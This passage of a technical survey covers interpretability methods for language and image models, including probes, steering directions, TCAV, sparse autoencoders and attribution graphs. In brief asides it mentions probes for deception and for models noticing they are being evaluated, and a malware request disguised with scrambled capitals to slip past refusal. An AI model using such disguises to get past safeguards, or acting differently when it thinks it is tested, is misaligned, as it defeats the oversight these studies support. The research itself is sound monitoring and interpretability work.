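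The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker than the fall to 7% suggests. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them destroys nearly all the information they carry. Removing 738 random dimensions lowered accuracy by 82 points, compared with 87 for the targeted removal. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the words masked, as they are in BERT's training, random and targeted removal left the same accuracy, 4.67%.

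A second control gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the layers after the deletion. This restored accuracy to 93% or more for most properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the deletion had also removed other information.

A null result also has several explanations. BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and the deletion removes only what a linear classifier can find. Barez and colleagues add that a redundant copy elsewhere could preserve the behaviour. They also describe a complementary test that patches only the component along the probe's direction to see whether it is enough to affect the answer.

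### Filters and patterns

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give very different directions for the same concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using an example from brain recordings. One channel records a signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the disturbance. The numbers below are invented.

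| Signal $s$ | Disturbance $d$ | Channel 1 ($s + d$) | Channel 2 ($d$) | Channel 1 − channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| +1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

Channel 1 alone cannot separate the two classes, since it is 2 in one negative case and −2 in one positive case. Subtracting channel 2 removes the disturbance, so the best classifier has weights $(1, -1)$. This classifier weights channel 2 as heavily as channel 1, although channel 2 contains no information about the signal. The class means are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so their difference, $(2, 0)$, lies entirely along channel 1.

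Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter, because they extract the signal while suppressing everything else. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. To get the pattern $a$ from a filter $w$, they multiply by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the data:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\text{Var}(w^\top h)}.$$

In the example,

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

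and the variance of the score is 1, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern in general has the same direction as the difference of means.

A classifier can give an uninformative channel more weight than an informative one. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and channel 2 has a correlation of 0.04. The best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1 and reaches a correlation of 0.92, because the noise in the two channels is correlated.

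The distinction matters for steering. Switching the concept from −1 to +1 while leaving the disturbance alone changes the activation by $(2, 0)$. Adding the filter $(1, -1)$ also raises the signal by 2, but it lowers the disturbance by 1, and other parts of the network may rely on whatever the disturbance represents. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) objects more generally that a probe's weights are an operation on activations, so adding them to an activation mixes two kinds of object.

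However, the pattern is not always the better direction for steering. If later layers subtract channel 2 from channel 1, as the classifier does, a step along the filter raises the output 1.41 times as much as a step of the same length along the pattern. If they use only channel 1, the filter step raises it 71% as much as the pattern step. The best direction for reading a concept therefore need not be the best for steering it, and finding the best steering direction requires more than activations and labels.

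Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared filters and patterns in image classifiers. They planted concepts in the images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so they could measure the true change in activations between the same image with and without the concept. Across three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the pattern was closer to this change, while the filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

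### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), an early method that combines a probe with a gradient to measure how a concept such as "striped" affects a class such as "zebra". A researcher trains a linear classifier to tell activations for images of striped things from those for random images, and takes its weight vector $v$ as the concept's direction. As in the earlier sentiment example, the gradient gives the rate of change along that direction, $\nabla F(h)^\top v$, where $F$ is now the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which this rate is positive. Even two random sets of images yield a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They accept the concept only if the average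 score differs significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, TCAV gave expected results, such as the importance of red for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

Because the TCAV score counts only signs, a barely detectable influence can score as high as a strong one. The gradient can also miss a concept whose effect has saturated. TCAV can even get the sign of an influence wrong, because its direction is a filter rather than a pattern. Suppose that, in the two-channel example, the class score is channel 1 plus twice channel 2, so the gradient is $(1, 2)$. Raising the signal raises channel 1 and therefore the class score. But the derivative along the filter is $1 - 2 = -1$, which gives a TCAV score of 0 and makes the concept look like evidence against the class. Along the pattern, the derivative is 1 and the TCAV score is 1.

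The filter's result also depends on how the channels are scaled. If channel 2 were ten times larger and later layers divided it by ten, the network would compute the same output. But the filter would become $(1, -0.1)$ and the gradient $(1, 0.2)$, so the derivative along the filter would change from −1 to 0.98. The derivative along the pattern would still be 1. Pahde and colleagues recommend using patterns for TCAV, partly because rescaling does not distort them.

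### Steering with probe directions

Recent experiments on language models mostly favour the difference of means for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models. A trained linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.942. For steering, another language model rated the outputs from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The trained probe's direction scored 0.098 overall and the difference of means scored 0.239, both far below the 0.894 scored by asking for the concept in the prompt.

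Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the directions in between as well. Their family of directions is

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. A small $\lambda$ gives a filter that compensates for correlated noise, and a very large one gives the difference of means. To make the comparison fair, they chose steering strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

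Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering, however, always worked best with a direction closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better than the difference of means. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched, so it came largely from the choice of texts.

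The general pattern has exceptions. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better for detection and the difference of means was better for steering for two behaviours, but the reverse held for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data. The best layer for steering sometimes came well before the best layer for detection.

Whether steering succeeds also depends on the rest of the network, as the two-channel example suggests. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored 24 families of concepts by how well they line up with the model's output projection. The continent a place belongs to had a peak score of 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Concepts related to odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. How well a probe's direction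 predicts the effect of an intervention therefore depends partly on gradients, and this relationship can be written exactly in mathematical form.

### Beyond the training data

A probe can pass a held-out test by relying on associations that hold only in its dataset. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, and the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example photographs wore suits. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a larger test of probes that predicted language learners' proficiency from their writing. Performance fell by 37.9% on collections of texts that the probes had not been trained on, apparently because the probes had learned to use language and topic. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) notes that probes for deception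 can fail in the same way.

Probes may transfer better between models than between datasets. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of their three models on neutral text, then used the maps to transfer probes and steering directions between models. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. The transferred steering directions, which were differences of means, kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, though imperfect maps may account for some of that loss.

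The difference of means has no trained weights, but it depends on the examples. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built 36 directions for evaluation awareness in each of ten models by pairing each of six wordings that announced a test with each of six that suggested ordinary use, wrapped around identical tasks. Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. A test on new tasks in the original wording would not have revealed that the direction depends on the wording.

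## Sparse dictionary features and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from activations alone, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a property that someone has already thought of. After training the SAE, researchers try to work out what its learned directions, called features, represent.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder gives every feature a score,

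$$p_j = e_j^\top (h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_j,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $e_j$ is the feature's encoder vector, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_j$ are learned constants. A selection rule turns the scores into coefficients $z_j$, most of which are zero. The decoder has a direction $d_j$ for each feature and adds these directions up in proportion to the coefficients:

$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

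The difference $h - \hat{h}$ is the reconstruction error. SAEs are trained to make this error small while using few features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies public SAEs for the small language model Pythia-70M that select 16 of their 32,768 features at each position. At the two layers the paper examines most closely, these SAEs leave 12.5% and 14.8% of the activation variance unexplained.

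Three selection rules are common. ReLU keeps every positive score, TopK keeps the $k$ largest positive scores, and JumpReLU keeps each score above its feature's own threshold. The table shows the coefficients each rule gives three features before and after a small change in their scores.

| Rule | Scores 5, 3.0, 2.9 | Scores 5, 2.8, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 3.0, 2.9 | 5, 2.8, 3.0 |
| TopK with $k = 2$ | 5, 3.0, 0 | 5, 0, 3.0 |
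| JumpReLU, thresholds of 2.95 | 5, 3.0, 0 | 5, 0, 3.0 |

Under ReLU, the coefficients change as little as the scores do. Under the other two rules, the third feature replaces the second, and both coefficients change by 3.0.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. On this view, the distinction between filters and patterns applies to SAEs too. An encoder vector is a filter, so it may partly serve to cancel out disturbances. A decoder direction is closer to a pattern, because the SAE rebuilds activations from these directions. This is why researchers normally steer with a feature's decoder direction.

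A small reconstruction error can hide large relative errors outside the highest-variance direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a few entries of the activation vector are so large that about 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in the other directions.

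The dominant direction also distorts feature rankings. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set the feature to zero. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. Among 50 features chosen at random, only 19 to 27 would have had no close match.

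TopK does not penalize large coefficients, so an SAE can build the dominant direction from many different sets of features. The features in each set point partly along that direction, and their other components cancel. Zeroing one of these features breaks the cancellation and damages the output. In the affected models, 4% to 39.5% of the top 50 features recurred in another run. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction raised that share to 73% to 99.5%. A large ablation effect can therefore reflect how a particular SAE divided up the activation, as well as what the model computes.

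### What a feature's label describes

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts on which its coefficient is highest and looking for what they have in common, or by asking a language model to do so. The coefficient depends on the encoder and the selection rule, so the label describes what activates the feature. The feature's effect on the output depends on its decoder direction and on the later layers, and the texts give no direct evidence about either.

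A feature's label can be wrong even about which inputs activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia, a public database of features, labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit this label did not activate the feature at all, because it responds specifically to the programming language Dart.

The part of an image where a feature is most active may also differ from the part that causes it to activate. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), a feature labelled "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor. Propagating relevance scores backwards from the feature to the image showed that spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused the activation. Attention moves information between patches before the activations reach the SAE, so an activation map alone can point to the wrong part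 of the image.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a case where the label confused input with output. They were studying how language models add two-digit numbers, a task small enough to check a feature on every possible problem. One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but from example texts they had taken it to represent sums ending in 5. Those additions always give a sum ending in 5, but so do many others that don't activate the feature.

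*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) argues that a feature's description should cover both what activates the feature and how the feature affects the model's output, and tests the two separately. Its methods describe the effect on output using tokens from the model's vocabulary, so they cannot describe an effect that no token expresses.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the two sides agree. They applied the logit lens to each feature's decoder direction to get the 20 tokens that it most promotes. A feature's input score is the fraction of its top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they raised the feature's coefficient strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked token from the list. If that token has probability $p$ and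 rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the output score is the increase in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p.$$

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored highly on both.

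The list for one feature in layer 8 consisted of variants of "primary". This feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered strongly with it, the model wrote "school school school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22, whose list included variants of "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

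The "primary" feature clearly affected the output. Its output score is low because the score counts only tokens on the feature's list, which does not include "school". A low output score is therefore evidence that a feature works poorly for producing the tokens on its list, but weak evidence that the model does not use the feature.

Filtering features by output score improved steering. The steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list without a filter, and 1.1 to 1.4 with only features that scored at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. However, this test favours the output score, because the test and the score use the same list of tokens.

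AxBench provides a more independent test, since another language model rates the steered texts. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter model, on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
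| Difference of means, original AxBench result | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Asking in the prompt, original AxBench result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement when they compare their filtered features with AxBench's original results. The gain over their own unfiltered rerun was smaller, at 86% for layer 20 and 21% for layer 31. They suggest the rerun scored higher than the original because it used different instructions or because the rating model is unstable. Either explanation would also make the comparison with the difference of means less certain. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked about twice as well as the best SAE steering.

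### Weighting features by their gradients

The output score requires a separate intervention for each feature. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, use gradients to estimate the influence of all the features at once. For an input of $N$ tokens, they score feature $j$ as

$$g_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} z_{n,j} \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_{n,j}},$$

where $z_{n,j}$ is the feature's coefficient at token $n$ and $F$ is the score of the model's answer. This is activation times gradient again, so it has the same errors as attribution patching to a baseline of zero.

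They tested it on questions about short passages, using an SAE for layer 9 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly, set the highest-ranked features to zero at every token, and counted how many answers were still exactly right.

| Features set to zero | Ranked by activation | Ranked by activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
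| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half the number active at the last token | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Zeroing the ten most active features changed fewer than one in ten answers, while zeroing the ten with the highest gradient-weighted scores changed almost half. The most active features are evidently not the ones that matter most for the answer. However, the gradient-weighted score estimates the effect of zeroing a feature, so we would expect it to do well on this test.

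In a harder test, Shu and colleagues removed the top features for one question and inserted those for another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer the second question instead. This worked best with ten features, when the model answered the second question in 8.0% of cases with gradient-weighted features and 4.6% with features ranked by activation. A ranking can therefore find features that an answer depends on without finding a set sufficient to produce a different answer.

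Ranking by gradient alone has the opposite weakness, because it can select features that are barely active. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) steered an image model with features chosen either by how sensitive a target feature was to them or by that sensitivity times their activation. Features chosen by sensitivity alone produced a larger response at low steering strengths, but the response saturated earlier and was less specific to the target. Many of these features were largely absent from the image, like unit B in the three-unit example, which has a large gradient and a tiny activation.

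Scores that use no gradient can be much further from the effects of steering. Guo and colleagues calculated regression coefficients from activations and outputs. For the features with the largest coefficients, the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effects.

Even a good score for individual features may not identify the best set. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that adding more of the top-ranked features eventually stopped helping or made steering worse. Some sets that combined top-ranked features with an equal number chosen at random from just below them in the ranking steered better than the top-ranked set.

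### Attribution graphs

A ranking shows which features affect an answer, but not how one feature leads to another. Attribution graphs show these steps by combining activations with derivatives. The nodes are mainly the features active on one prompt, and the edges are derivatives that measure how much each feature contributes to later ones.

For SAEs at two successive layers, Li writes the graph as a product of three matrices:

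$$W = EJD.$$

The columns of $D$ are the earlier SAE's decoder directions, $J$ is the Jacobian from the earlier activation to the later one, and the rows of $E$ are the later SAE's encoder vectors. $D$ turns a change in an earlier feature's coefficient into a change in the earlier activation, $J$ turns that into a change in the later activation, and $E$ turns that into changes in the later features' scores. The entry $W_{ji}$ is therefore the derivative of later feature $j$'s score with respect to earlier feature $i$'s coefficient. If $W_{ji}$ is 0.5 and feature $i$ has a coefficient of 4, the edge from $i$ to $j$ has a weight of $0.5 \times 4 = 2$.

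Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a version that covers the whole network. Instead of SAEs, they trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Substituting these predictions for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those with very predictable continuations.

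To study a particular prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in as extra nodes, so that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly. They also hold several things fixed at the values they take on that prompt:

- the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from every other position
- the denominators that rescale the residual stream between layers
- the outputs of the original MLPs, so that effects pass through the transcoder's features instead

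With these held fixed, each feature's score before the selection rule is a linear function of the earlier nodes and equals the sum of its incoming edges. This property corresponds to completeness in integrated gradients.

On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph showed two main paths. One led from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports, and the other from "Michael Jordan" to features related to basketball. Ablating the features at the start of either path strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other path, as the graph predicted.

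For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed separate paths for the last digit of the sum and its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, and suppressing those for a number ending in 9 changed it to 91. These interventions confirmed that there was a separate path for the last digit, but they did not support a simple account of how it works. If the model had added the remaining digit to itself, the first answer would be 98 (9 + 9 = 18), but the second would be 92 (6 + 6 = 12).

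Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graphs with many ablations. When they ablated one feature and measured the effect on another, that effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the first feature's influence on the second in the graph. A feature's influence through all paths predicted its effect on the output much better than the size of its activation or its direct edge to the output alone. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

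*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related objection. An attribution graph directly explains the replacement model, and it explains the original model only if the replacement is faithful. Matching the original's output on one prompt is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the added error nodes guarantee the match.

### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the model's next word, "Sally", came from the earlier "Sally", but not that attention went there because the preceding word was "Aunt" in both places. Similarly, when the model picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the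 graph traces the answer to the letter B but not to the fact that 1945 is the right year. Their perturbation experiments also held the attention patterns fixed, so they could not have detected effects that depend on attention.

Choosing nodes by activation also omits features that affect the output by being suppressed. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model answers a question because of this suppression, the declining features are inactive and do not appear in the graph. To find such features, the researchers compared prompts about a known person, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin".

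Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path cannot be traced back past one. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

Groups at several organizations have since reproduced many of the original findings in smaller open models. A joint review by researchers from five of these organizations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes attribution graphs as execution traces, because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers have found evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show many separate features for particular combinations of digits. The review suggests that transcoders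 can break up this geometric structure because they are trained to preserve information but not its geometry.

### When an intervention changes the selection

The edges of an attribution graph predict changes in encoder scores, but researchers usually want to know how the coefficients change. The standard approach adds the predicted changes to the coefficients of the features already selected and leaves all other coefficients at zero.

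Suppose the later SAE uses TopK with $k = 2$, and zeroing an earlier feature changes the scores of three later features from 5, 3.0 and 2.9 to 5, 2.8 and 3.0, as in the table of selection rules. Even if the graph predicts the new scores perfectly, it still keeps the first two features, so it gives coefficients of (5, 2.8, 0) instead of the true (5, 0, 3.0).

Li measures such errors relative to the size of the true change. Here the coefficients change by (0, −3.0, 3.0), a vector of length 4.24. The prediction misses the true coefficients by (0, 2.8, −3.0), a vector of length 4.10. The relative error is therefore 0.97, hardly better than the error of 1 from predicting no change.

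Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to the score of every feature, selected or not, and then reapplies the TopK rule. This gives the correct answer in the example. The graph is named after a feature's margin, which is how far its score would have to move for the feature to enter or leave the selection. The second and third features both have margins of only 0.1, so small changes can swap them.

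Such swaps are common. Across five public pairs of TopK SAEs for Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed the selection at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection did change, the features that entered or left accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients. Li gives these median relative errors for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M:

| Change to the earlier feature | Original selection | Selecting again |
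|---|---|---|
| Reduced by 10% | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Halved | 0.702 | 0.042 |
| Set to zero | 0.739 | 0.121 |

Attribution patching's errors come from curvature in the language model. Selecting features again with the same derivatives removes most of the errors in the middle column, so those errors mostly have a different cause. A comparison with ReLU SAEs supports this explanation. Their coefficients do not jump when features enter or leave, and zeroing a feature gave an error of only 0.075 with the original selection and 0.022 with the margin graph.

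The margin graph has limited practical use for calculating coefficients. In one of Li's experiments, it took 10.3 milliseconds on an A100 GPU for the 48 interventions at one position, while rerunning the model's next layer took 2.93 milliseconds and gave exact results. The margin graph also lost its advantage over the standard graph on Pythia-70M when Li zeroed all 16 selected features at once, with an error of 0.670 compared with 0.631.

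The margin graph predicted the coefficients better than the standard graph did, but it predicted the model's output worse. Li put each graph's predicted coefficients into Pythia-70M at layer 4 and measured the change in the model's preference for the verb form that agreed with the subject. Compared with the effect of the real intervention, the average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237, so the margin graph did worse than that baseline.

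In the three-feature example, suppose the second and third features have perpendicular decoder directions of length 1. When the third replaces the second, the reconstruction moves by a distance of 4.24. But the scores change by only 0.1 and 0.2, and the model's activation may move very little. If so, the reconstruction error must move by almost the same distance in the opposite direction, because the activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the error.

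Li's experiment inserted the new coefficients but kept the reconstruction error from before the intervention. With the margin graph, nothing cancelled the large change in the reconstruction, so it affected all the later layers. The standard graph would have changed the reconstruction by only 0.2. In the public TopK SAEs, the entering and leaving features typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the activation.

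The cutoff between selected and unselected features is part of the SAE, not the language model. The margin graph accurately predicts which features turn on or off, but part of that change is only in how the SAE describes nearly the same activation. Li tested the effect on outputs with only one task and one pair of SAEs, so other tasks may give different results.

Ignoring changes in the reconstruction error also makes predictions over several layers less accurate. Li predicted coefficients two layers ahead by first predicting the middle layer's coefficients and turning them back into an activation. The relative error was 0.884 with the original selection and 0.999 with the margin graph. Taking one derivative through both layers, without using the middle SAE, reduced the error to 0.053. This is a reason to be cautious about long paths in other feature graphs, which also pass effects from feature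 to feature and treat the reconstruction errors as fixed.

Selecting features also makes graphs from different training runs look less alike than they are. Li trained several SAEs on the same layers from different random starts and rewrote each one's features as combinations of a few features from another. These combinations reproduced 85% of a graph, by squared size, using all of the other SAE's features, but only 47% using its selected features. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference.

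### Graphs made from neurons

A graph whose nodes are the model's own neurons needs no dictionary, so it has no reconstruction error and no artificial cutoff. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that such a graph can need about as few nodes as one made from SAE features. Many researchers had assumed it would need far too many, because one concept may involve many neurons.

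Their main test used subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They scored every possible node using 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring nodes, and set all the others to their average values. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained on 40 new pairs. They also ablated only the chosen nodes to check that the preference disappeared.

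Earlier comparisons treated the entries of an MLP's output vector as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden units inside the MLP, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, whereas the output vector mixes the units together.

The other choice was to score the neurons with relevance patching instead of integrated gradients. About 200 neurons were then enough to preserve the model's preference almost completely, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. This matched the results for SAE features without training an SAE. Relevance patching also needed only one backward pass per prompt, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

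Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features gave clearly better graphs than neurons did, but they kept only neurons whose activation was above a threshold. Arora and colleagues point out that nobody had tried the same gradient-based tracing with neurons in place of transcoder features. Some of the transcoder's apparent advantage may therefore have come from how the researchers chose the neurons.

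Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including groups for Texas, for saying a capital and for saying Austin, which matched those in an earlier transcoder graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their supposed roles. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Steering a single neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

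The neuron graphs are still hard to read. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to preserve more than 80% of the model's preference. Like the transcoder graphs, neuron graphs made with relevance patching don't explain attention. The evidence that neurons match SAE features comes mainly from a simple grammatical task with a fixed sentence template.

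Using neurons does not solve the labelling problem either. In the Dallas example, an automatic system chose the description that best predicted each neuron's activations, so the descriptions cover only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron affects. *ADAG* (2026) uses attribution to produce two descriptions of each group of neurons in a circuit, one based on the parts of the prompt that contribute to the neurons and the other on the outputs they contribute to.

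## Why probe scores and gradient scores disagree

Suppose a sparse autoencoder feature tends to be more active on prompts where a language model gives the right answer a higher probability. We could predict the effect of steering with this feature in two ways. One is to regress the answer's log-probability on the feature's activity across prompts and take the slope. The other is to use a backward pass to compute the derivative of the log-probability along the feature's direction. Guo and colleagues derived an exact formula for the difference between these predictions and measured it in four language models.

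### Two predictions for one edit

Let $d$ be the feature's decoder direction, with length 1, and $h$ the activation at the last token of the prompt. The feature's score is $s = d^\top h$. Regressing the output $Y$ on this score gives the coefficient

$$\beta = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, Y)}{\text{Var}(s)}.$$

This regression is a probe, although it predicts the model's own output instead of a label such as "sycophantic". Write $H$ for the activations at all positions and $\Delta(H)$ for an edit to them. If the edit changes the score by $a$ on average, the probe-implied change in the output is

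$$\rho(\Delta) = a\beta.$$

As before, the first-order effect of the same edit is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right],$$

which is the attribution-patching estimate averaged over prompts. If $\beta$ is 0.5, an edit that raises the score by 2 has a probe-implied change of 1, whatever the later layers do with the edited activation. The first-order effect depends on those layers through the gradient.

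### Directions that the prompts never vary

Guo and colleagues first ask whether activations and outputs from ordinary prompts could ever determine the first-order effect. Suppose two prompts have activations (1, 2) and (3, 2) and outputs of 1 and 3. The output might be the first activation value, or it might be that value plus 100 times the amount by which the second value exceeds 2. Both rules fit the data, but adding 1 to the second value changes the output by 0 under the first rule and by 100 under the second.

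In general, let $x_0$ be the activation on one of the prompts, and let $\zeta$ be any vector at right angles to all the differences between the prompts' activations. The function

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_0)$$

gives the same output as $F$ on every prompt, but its gradient differs by $\zeta$. A suitable choice of $\zeta$ can give an edit any first-order effect at all, positive or negative, unless the average edit is an exact combination of the differences between the prompts' activations.

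Correlations, rank tests, differences between class means and probe coefficients depend only on the activations and outputs, so they are identical for $F$ and $F_\zeta$, as is any other statistic calculated from the same data. To tell the two functions apart, the researcher needs either prompts that vary the missing direction or access to the network's weights, from which the gradient can be computed.

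Guo and colleagues compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length, because otherwise the regression would mostly measure differences between answers and lengths. Each group had at most eleven prompts, whose differences span at most ten dimensions. For a typical feature, the part of the steering edit outside those dimensions was over 99.9% as long as the whole edit. More prompts would cover more directions, so this figure does not show how much activations vary in general.

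The argument extends the earlier result about the bank's loan score, where gradients in directions along which no real applicants varied were misleading about the bank's decisions. Such gradients are useful for steering, because a steering edit moves the activation in those directions.

### Three sources of the gap

The difference between the two predictions is the sum of three terms:

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = \underbrace{S}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{C}_{\text{omitted variable}} - \underbrace{E}_{\text{edit–gradient covariance}}.$$

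Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The table also includes the actual average effect of the full edit, which is easy to calculate in these cases.

| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe-implied change | First-order effect | Actual effect | Non-zero term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | $S = -2$ |
| $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | $C = 1$ |
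| 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | $E = -0.5$ |

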